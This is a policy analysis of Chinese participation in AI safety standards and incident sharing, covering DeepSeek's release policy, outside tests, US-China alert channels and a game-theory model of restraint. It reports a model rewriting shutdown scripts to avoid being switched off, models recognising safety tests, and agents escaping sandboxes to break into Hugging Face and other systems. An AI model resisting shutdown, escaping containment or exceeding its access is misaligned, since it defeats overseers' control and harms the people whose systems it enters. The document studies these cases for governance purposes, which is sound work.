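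## Whether common safety standards need Chinese members

A host such as Amazon could refuse a new Chinese model until outsiders had tested it, but someone would first have to decide which tests count and what result should stop a release. If Chinese and Western developers set different standards, customers can't easily compare their models, and a developer can follow whichever standard is looser. Advocates of inclusion expect the standards to diverge if Western bodies write theirs without Chinese members.

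Written rules since 2024 mostly contradict the claim that common safety standards need Chinese members. Chinese institutions have named the same dangers as Western ones, sometimes in almost the same words, without belonging to the bodies that named them first. The two sides differ much more in what developers publish and who checks it.

### Chinese rules that follow foreign texts

Chinese companies made their December 2024 pledges through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. The pledges follow the Seoul text. Among other things, the companies promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find weaknesses.

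In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The resemblance was partly in name, because the association had few resources of its own.

The framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 had more substance. It separates red lines, which no model should cross, from yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and published the results in a study of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observed in his newsletter, Import AI, that the laboratory's concerns and findings were close to those of Western researchers, despite the different political systems.

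The Chinese government has updated its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024, reaching version 3.0 in 2026. The 2025 version included provisions on weapons misuse and loss of control, but it was still guidance, with no penalty for developers who ignored it.

China took none of these steps as a member of a Western body, but its institutions did need public Western texts. Such texts may become less available. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep some of the rules of their planned standards authority private, and the American government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified. Chinese institutions can't copy secret rules or tests, so leaving them out may cause more divergence in future than it has so far.

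### How DeepSeek's release policy works

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on severe risks. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights, so most of the policy is about deciding when that is safe.

DeepSeek will test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, its testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ability and tendency are separate questions because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

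Filters protect DeepSeek's website and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, but not downloaded copies. The company will therefore approve hosted service and open-weight release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing any weights, it will retest the model in all four areas with the filters off.

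DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each area by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tiers, because a model with mediocre average scores might still be unusually good at hacking.

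| Tier | Level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
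| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how far a model is from being too dangerous to release. The policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer protections that still work after release, which favours changes to a model's training over filters. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

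A new AI ethics committee supervises the policy and carries it out. *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek promises to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases, but the committee that makes the final decision includes people whose work depends on new products. The committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need.

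The policy gives DeepSeek broad discretion. It sets no fixed numerical limits, and the company has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. An outsider who disagreed with an L3 release would have little to examine before the weights were public.

### Thresholds that rivals can move

Because DeepSeek compares its models with those of its competitors, a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. On ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. If DeepSeek used only that test, a DeepSeek model that scored 28% would have been L2 while GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, the same model would have been L1, and DeepSeek could have released it without the committee's approval.

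DeepSeek can defend this on the grounds that another weaker model gives attackers little when they can already download a better one. Its staff must also record how much a release adds to existing risk and how risks accumulate across releases. But a model can also add danger by being cheap to run. In the British hacking tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost far less to run than GLM-5.2.

The top threshold, L3, also depends on what American companies offer. DeepSeek can publish more dangerous weights without reaching L3 if those companies offer stronger models, and will reach it sooner if they stop.

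Western companies have similarly left themselves room to loosen their rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The least careful developer, whatever its nationality, can then weaken everyone else's rules. A limit set in advance, such as a particular success rate on a particular test, would prevent this only if the main open-weight developers all accepted it. DeepSeek can copy a definition from abroad on its own, but it has good commercial reasons not to adopt a fixed limit before Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba do. A Chinese or international body to which they all belong could help.

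### Comparison with the European code

DeepSeek's choice of words suggests that European rules influenced its policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's policy covers the same four areas but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

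DeepSeek's definition of loss of control is closer still. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that it covers cases in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model, and lists behaviours such as self-replication, deception and power-seeking. The European code has nearly the same definition and lists the same behaviours in the same order.

A company that wants European customers has a reason to borrow this language. The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere who put general-purpose models on the European market, and its exemption for open-source models does not extend to those that pose systemic risks. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories, but signing is voluntary and the Act applies to companies that don't sign.

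Under the code, a developer must define its risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, hosts a framework text based on the code and on California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Under this framework, developers compare their test results with such tiers before deciding on development, release or use. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life, but the conditions attached to its tiers apply to publishing weights, which comes at the end.

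The larger difference is who checks compliance. A company that follows the European code sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, it must also use independent evaluators. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No outside body enforces DeepSeek's policy, and the company's own committee decides whether it has complied. 刘 doubts that companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with profit.

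European law could apply to DeepSeek's models as it does to OpenAI's. A regulator that controls access to a large market can hold Chinese and American developers to the same rules without getting either to join a safety body, which weakens the argument that developers must belong to the same body to share standards. European law also explains much of DeepSeek's wording better than any contact with the Frontier Model Forum does. It works less well on developers who don't care about European customers.

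### What outside testers found

DeepSeek has also begun to pay for outside tests. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of its leading model and appeared about a week before DeepSeek published the policy. Concordia AI, whose staff had briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco the month before, designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and, according to Concordia AI, could not revise or veto the findings.

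The testers reached the model through its API, with and without added filters. They compared it with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models in every area they tested, and much safer than its predecessor. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

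Its safeguards were weaker. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. Without filters, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had described similar findings from a Chinese safety group in October, including that a DeepSeek model could disable software meant to shut it down.

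The shutdown figures are less certain than they look. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised well-known tests, including the one for shutdown resistance, and a model may behave differently in ordinary use than in a test it recognises. The model also recognised Agentic Misalignment, a test from Anthropic. Chinese and American evaluators already use some of the same tests and face the same problem with them.

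If DeepSeek had agreed with Concordia AI's assessment, V4 Pro would probably have been an L1 model under the new policy, because its dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models. The company could then have published it without asking the ethics committee, despite its behaviour in the shutdown tests. The testers could still have objected, because the standard assessment covers a model's tendencies. But the extra scrutiny depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a weaker model would not trigger it even if it resisted shutdown.

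Concordia AI's results came out more than three months after the release of the version they describe. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. Testing an open-weight model before release is much more useful than testing it afterward.

### What developers publish and whether they keep their promises

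Most Chinese releases come with no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only nine, or 1.1%, had results at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

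The count includes only what companies publish, and they may have tested more models privately. It covers an average of 95 releases per company, probably including many small models and minor updates. It also goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests. A fairer comparison would include only leading models released since 2025 and apply the same method to American companies. But even if only one release in ten was important enough to need published tests, and all nine early results belonged to that group, the share would be only about 10%.

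DeepSeek's policy should improve the company's own record. DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, stating which risks it assessed and summarising the results and the reasons for publication. Anyone can check whether it does so. Until recently it had a poor reputation for this. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised it over the testing of V3.2, a model released in December 2025. The article described V3.2 as probably too weak to be dangerous, but argued that a developer has to test models before release to know when one is dangerous.

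The Seoul commitments are a more direct test of whether taking part changes what companies do. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By the end of that year, twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published one. The eight that had not were all three Chinese signatories and five companies from other countries.

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, yet it has published a more detailed policy than the Chinese signatories produced by the deadline. Signing has been a poor predictor of what Chinese companies do. Supporters of exclusion can take this as proof that invitations achieve little, although nobody checked whether the signatories kept their Seoul promises.

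### Restrictions that stop at the border

MiniMax has since shown some restraint by holding back certain abilities from the public release of its M4 model in December 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax said that M4 had broken published encryption schemes and found serious unknown flaws in widely used software. In tests, the model had also combined flaws to escape its restricted environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax will offer the withheld abilities only to a limited group of research institutions in China.

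Western safety bodies would generally welcome a decision to withhold such abilities, but this one also keeps foreign testers away from them. It fits a wider change in Chinese policy. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging approach under which developers would release basic abilities freely and submit frontier ones to a security review. The most sensitive models would stay in China. DeepSeek's tiers may therefore reflect Chinese policy as well as EU policy.

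American developers have made comparable choices about their best hacking models. If both countries continue this way, they could have similar rules for their most dangerous models but no way to check that the other follows them. Western testers can download open-weight models, but they would need an agreement to examine a model that stays in China. The case for some form of joint testing therefore grows as Chinese developers become more careful about releasing weights.

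### What happened after Washington listed Huawei

A country that excludes others can also lose some influence over standards. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List. American companies were unsure whether discussing a technical proposal with Huawei's engineers counted as an unlicensed export, so some held back in the bodies that write standards for mobile networks, while Huawei continued to contribute.

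The department corrected this in June 2020. An interim rule let American companies share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard in a recognised body. The department said that Huawei's listing should not keep Americans out of standards work in which Huawei was widely involved. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other organisations on the Entity List and to some software, and it revised the rules again in July 2024. Officials under both Trump and Biden thus decided that American influence over standards was worth some contact with blacklisted companies.

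Because the exception is no longer specific to Huawei, it can help American companies work with Zhipu on AI safety standards. It applies when the participants intend to publish the resulting standard, so it suits work on testing methods and definitions of incidents.

The comparison with Huawei fails in two ways. First, phones and networks have to work together, so a manufacturer that ignores the common standard can't sell its products. An AI model works just as well if its developer ignores every safety standard, so developers don't face the same pressure to adopt a common one. Second, Huawei was already a member of the telecommunications bodies and gained influence there when American participants stayed silent. Chinese developers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, and American companies lose no votes or drafting rights there by keeping them out.

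American companies are more likely to repeat the Huawei mistake in bodies that already have Chinese members. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. If American developers neglect that committee and put most of their effort into their own standards authority, Chinese delegates will have more say over the committee's texts. World Trade Organization rules would favour those texts over national standards.

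The exception is much less useful for confidential warnings. An American company that told Zhipu about an unrepaired flaw would not be helping to write a public standard, so the exception would not protect it.

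## What incident information is lost, and what happens to it when it is shared

Incident information consists of reports that others could use to protect themselves from AI misuse, malfunction, loss of control or exploitable flaws. Developers outside a safety body miss its confidential reports, and its members may never hear about incidents at the companies they excluded. Both the loss to each side and the harm a hostile recipient could do with a report depend on the kind of incident.

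### What different warnings give away

A report of an exploitable flaw helps every developer with the same weakness, but it also helps attackers until those developers repair it. Software makers can often repair a flaw within weeks, after which a leak does less damage. Jailbreaks are harder to fix because a model trained to refuse one version of a prompt may still accept another. A leaked jailbreak for an open-weight model can keep working for as long as people run downloaded copies.

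A report on a misuse campaign describes what criminals or spies did with a model and how its developer recognised them, so that other developers can look for the same group among their own customers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. If Anthropic had warned DeepSeek in confidence during its investigation, and the warning had reached the attackers, they would have learned which of their habits gave them away. A warning about an ordinary criminal gang carries much less of this risk, because Beijing usually has no reason to protect the gang.

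Testers who find a dangerous capability in one model can tell developers of similar models what to test for and tell defenders what to prepare for. Sharing only the finding reveals little except that the capability is achievable. The prompts and tools used to elicit it are more sensitive, because a recipient could use them on its own models.

If developers lose control of an AI system, people whose computers it might reach need to know how to recognise and block it, and other developers need to know how it escaped. A hostile recipient of this information could use the same escape method before it was blocked, or use the incident as propaganda. But an alert that only identifies the affected systems and explains how to cut off the AI would be of little use to an attacker.

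### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented loss-of-control event is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A group of 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents had been allowed to fetch software packages through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software, which Willison (2026) identified as JFrog's Artifactory, and used the flaw to reach the internet.

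Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives the dates of the attack, and Rescana, a security company, adds when OpenAI found out:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first action that investigators could recover. About an hour and a half later they have full control of a computer outside OpenAI. |
| 11 | They enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
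| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 18–19 | OpenAI finds evidence in its own logs. |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Other developers therefore learned of the attack from its victim, three days after it ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies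 say*.

Technical detail took longer to appear. In late July, Hugging Face released a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI also published a short update and promised more within weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. By then, JFrog's public release notes already listed eight flaws.

### What Chinese companies needed to know

No Chinese company was a known victim, but several had reason to want early information. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models on Hugging Face, so they needed to know whether anyone had altered the files or stolen their account credentials. Hugging Face publicly answered the question about the files on 16 July and promised to contact affected customers. Chinese companies could get this information as customers, without belonging to a safety body.

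Alibaba also runs ModelScope, which hosts open models much as Hugging Face does. Its security staff needed to know how the agents had entered and what traces they left, ideally by 11 July, in case the swarm moved on to similar sites. Chinese developers that train agents behind the same JFrog software needed to know about the flaw as soon as JFrog had a fix, and before others worked out how to exploit it.

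As members of the Frontier Model Forum, Chinese companies could have learned some of this earlier, but only by days. OpenAI did not find the evidence until 18 or 19 July, so a private warning about its role could have given other members at most three days' advance notice. Technical details could have reached them about ten days early. Exclusion did Chinese companies little harm in this case because the victim went public quickly.

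Excluding Chinese developers would have done more harm if the attack had stayed secret. When a developer contains an escape on its own computers, there is no outside victim to disclose it, and the developer may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Other developers with similar test environments would then learn about the weakness only if someone told them confidentially or their own agents found it.

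Speed would also have mattered more if the agents had broken into ModelScope instead. From 11 July until OpenAI's announcement ten days later, Chinese investigators would have faced a sophisticated attack by unidentified AI agents. If they had traced it to American computers, they might have suspected American intelligence agencies. Even a perfect hotline between the two governments would not have helped for the first week, because OpenAI had not yet found the evidence.

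### An incident that begins in a Chinese laboratory

MiniMax's M4 model has escaped a restricted environment in tests and attacked the company's own systems. If a similar Chinese model broke into the network of an American hospital, investigators would see a skilled attack from China and, after years of Chinese state hacking, would probably assume the state was responsible. They would need to learn within hours that it was an accident, which systems the model had entered and how to shut it out.

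The developer would be the first to know about the incident if it was monitoring its agents well. The Chinese government would probably hear soon afterwards, since rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But a Chinese developer outside Western safety bodies has no established contacts at American companies, and its staff might not dare to call them without official permission.

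American developers would also miss the technical lesson. If a Chinese model found a new way out of a common type of test environment, OpenAI and Anthropic would want to fix the same weakness in their own. As Chinese models improve, they will reveal more of these weaknesses, and American companies will miss more if Chinese developers are excluded. Even if Chinese developers were admitted, they might not report these incidents. Most of them publish no safety results even for routine releases, and Chinese law restricts what they may tell foreigners about unrepaired flaws.

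### The channel between Washington and Beijing

For now, the main planned route for such a warning is through the two governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, and the presidents agreed on a channel days later.

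The published agreement is very short. The White House and China's State Council announced the dialogue and the channel in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had adopted, while the Chinese text calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

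On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A direct alert would suit the hypothetical attack on a hospital, where the greatest danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an act of war. It would be less useful to developers repairing their systems, because engineers need technical detail that diplomats may not have or may not want to share.

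The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for it and China's public summary did not include the subjects Bessent expected to discuss, such as checks on models before release.

Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The article mentions neither the guardrails nor the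 incident channel. The most specific result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions, which concerns weapons policy rather than warnings.

The Shenzhen summit therefore settled almost nothing about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the leaders reached no new agreement on advanced technology. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Ng expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could return to the subject.

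#### What the governments have not decided

The largest gap is the lack of a clear threshold for sending an alert. The White House announcement does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Real cases show how hard it is to set a threshold. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Unauthorized entry into a foreign government's system sounds serious, but the model did little apparent damage, and neither China nor the United States was the victim. The attack on Hugging Face was far more alarming, but it did not obviously threaten China's national security.

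If the threshold is too high, the channel will miss the incidents others could learn from, but if it is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they may overlook an urgent one. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could still misread a technical accident as an attack without shared criteria and an agreed response.

Neither government has said who will answer an alert. If the job falls to the trade negotiators, they will need technical staff on call to judge whether an alert is credible.

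Companies have no announced role in the alert system that the US and China are exploring, although they run the models and would usually be the first to know of an incident. A government can pass on only what a company has told it. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore questioned whether the two sides would use the system effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, arguing that agreed contacts and procedures could clarify each side's intentions early in a crisis.

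#### The record of earlier hotlines

Earlier communication lines between Washington and Beijing often failed when officials needed them. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island in 2001, American diplomats again struggled for hours to get an answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

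These failures had more to do with politics than with equipment. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position, and Beijing has suspended military contacts to show displeasure. The AI channel could fail for the same reasons, particularly if an incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

Using the channel routinely might help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". American and Soviet operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour, so they would have quickly noticed if nobody was at the other end. Washington and Beijing could exchange reports of minor AI incidents every month, which would also show whether they were applying the same threshold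 for reporting.

### Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese companies

Opponents of sharing incident information with Chinese companies can point to the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which shared such information with them for years. Microsoft set it up in 2008 to tell security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the fixes. Attackers study each fix to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed the fix. With early notice, a security company can have its own protection ready on the day of release. Chinese companies joined because they protect many computers that run Windows.

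Microsoft runs a program that gives security companies early details of flaws in its software, under a confidentiality agreement. In 2012 it expelled Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese maker of network security equipment, for breaking that agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of flaws that hackers linked to China were exploiting in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software.

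The most damaging suspected leak, in 2025, involved SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. A researcher demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Microsoft told members of the programme about them in three groups, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest. The first known attacks came on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released a fix. The fix was incomplete, and attackers went on to break into more than 400 organisations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Microsoft attributed attacks to two groups working for the Chinese state and a third based in China.

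The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that a Chinese member leaked the details. Microsoft has not publicly identified a source. Attackers could have found the flaws independently once they knew of the Berlin demonstration. Microsoft's own staff also had the information, and ProPublica reported that the company had used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint. The case is good evidence that leaked early warnings can do harm, but weaker evidence that membership caused this attack.

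Microsoft changed the programme without waiting for proof. In August 2025 it told Bloomberg that it would no longer give proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Instead, those companies would get a general written description at the same time as the repair. Chinese companies could remain in the programme, but they lost the advance notice that had made it most useful.

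An AI safety body could adopt the same rule, and it would suit flaws in ordinary software such as Artifactory. Jailbreaks are harder because the developer may never have a complete fix. Waiting for one could mean Chinese developers never hear about the weakness, but sharing it early could leave American models exposed for months.

### China's rule on reporting software flaws

The Chinese law behind Microsoft's decision, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, took effect on 1 September 2021. It requires companies that provide network products, including software, to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The report must cover the affected versions, the technical features of the flaw and the harm it could do. The ministry shares these reports with the public security ministry and the national cybersecurity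 response centre.

Intelligence agencies may also see the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how vulnerability information could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A flaw that a company takes six weeks to repair could then be available to government hackers for almost all of that time.

Other governments also collect information on flaws. Since September 2026, European Union law has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. China's reporting requirement is broader because it also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are the most valuable to an attacker.

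The Chinese government has shown that it expects early notice of software flaws. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in software around the world, and followed normal international practice by telling the American foundation that maintains the component. China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Other Chinese companies could see this penalty.

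If OpenAI told Zhipu about a weakness that Zhipu's software shared, Zhipu would have two days to report it to the ministry. If only OpenAI's product was affected, the rule would encourage a report but not clearly require one. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product, since the regulations were written for conventional software and equipment. A cautious American company would assume that the ministry would learn of any flaw serious enough to be worth sharing.

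The regulations also restrict what Chinese companies can share abroad. A Chinese company may report an unpublished flaw to the foreign company whose product contains it, but not to other foreign organisations. MiniMax says M4 found serious unknown flaws in widely used software. It could lawfully warn the makers of that software, but could not give the same details to a group of American AI developers before publication. A Chinese member of the Frontier Model Forum would therefore have to pass some warnings to its government and withhold others from fellow members.

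This is a strong reason to keep unrepaired flaws out of any wider exchange, but it does not apply to every incident. A company can describe how its agents behaved, or warn a victim that the agents are inside its network, without revealing a flaw that others could exploit. Such a warning would still reach the Chinese government, but the sender of an emergency alert would usually want that.

### How the space agencies exchanged a warning

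The United States and China already exchange one kind of urgent safety warning despite legal restrictions on cooperation. Since 2011, US budget law has prohibited NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it first certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. NASA has still sent China notes when their satellites seemed likely to collide.

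In 2025, the Chinese space agency contacted NASA for the first time. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that October that the Chinese had noticed a possible collision, asked NASA not to manoeuvre its satellite and offered to move their own. The agencies only had to identify the satellites and agree which one would move, which they could do without a joint programme. They had to agree because the satellites could collide if both agencies moved theirs without telling each other.

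An AI alert could be almost as narrow. The sender might report that agents had escaped, list the computers they were using and ask the recipient to block them. Neither side would have to reveal a model's design or an unfixed flaw. A ban on Chinese membership in safety bodies need not prevent such contact.

AI alerts would be harder to trust than satellite warnings. Both space agencies can track satellites, so each can check the other's warning. A government that hears of a runaway Chinese or American model can't see inside the laboratory, and might wonder whether the sender was disguising a deliberate attack as an accident. The sender could share logs of the agents' actions, but those might expose confidential details of its systems. The two governments could agree in advance on a short set of records to support an alert, such as the times of the agents' actions and the network addresses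 they used, which the victim could compare with its own logs.

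## Whether Chinese developers would match a Western slowdown

A party that sends a warning about a satellite gives up almost nothing, but a developer that slows down may lose customers, revenue and its lead. The developer therefore wants some assurance that its rivals will slow down too. In reciprocal restraint, each side slows or limits its development on condition that the other does the same. Supporters of inclusion hope that common membership in safety bodies would make such a bargain easier to reach and keep.

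### Why restraint by one side may fail

Suppose two sides decide every six months whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the side making the choice, on an arbitrary scale.

| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side scores one point more by racing, whatever the other side does. Both therefore race and score 1 each, although each would score 3 if both held back.

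The two sides can escape it if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they agree to hold back, and the agreement ends for good if either catches the other racing. A side that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 at first, but if caught, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period.

Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat in any one period, and let *d* be how much a side values the next period compared with the present one. Losing one point in every future period then costs *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

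2*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or equivalently *d* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*)

At *d* = 0.6, the expected loss is 3*q*, so *q* must be at least one third.

| Chance of catching a cheat in each period | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 33% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

If nobody can detect cheating, restraint fails at any *d* below 1.

*d* depends partly on how soon each side expects the race to end. If a government values the next period at 0.8 of the present one but sees a one-in-four chance that somebody wins decisively before then, its *d* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Faster AI progress lowers *d*, so an agreement needs better detection as the danger grows.

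False alarms make restraint even harder to sustain. If monitoring wrongly reports cheating in 10% of honest periods, and each report ends the agreement, restraint is worth less because the agreement may end by mistake. At *d* = 0.6, the chance of an alarm when someone cheats must then rise from 33% to about 48% for restraint to hold.

### When an unsafe race also harms the winner

The payoff of 4 for racing alone leaves out the risk that a developer that skips safety work to get ahead might lose control of its own systems. If this risk lowers the payoff to 2.5, a side that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, since mutual restraint yields 3. Neither side then needs a threat of punishment.

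Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because racing is then worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. Each side therefore needs confidence that the other will restrain, which is why game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraining is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* is more than two thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint would still race if each gave the other only a 50% chance of keeping its word.

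In their 2025 paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a race would also endanger the winner by making war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

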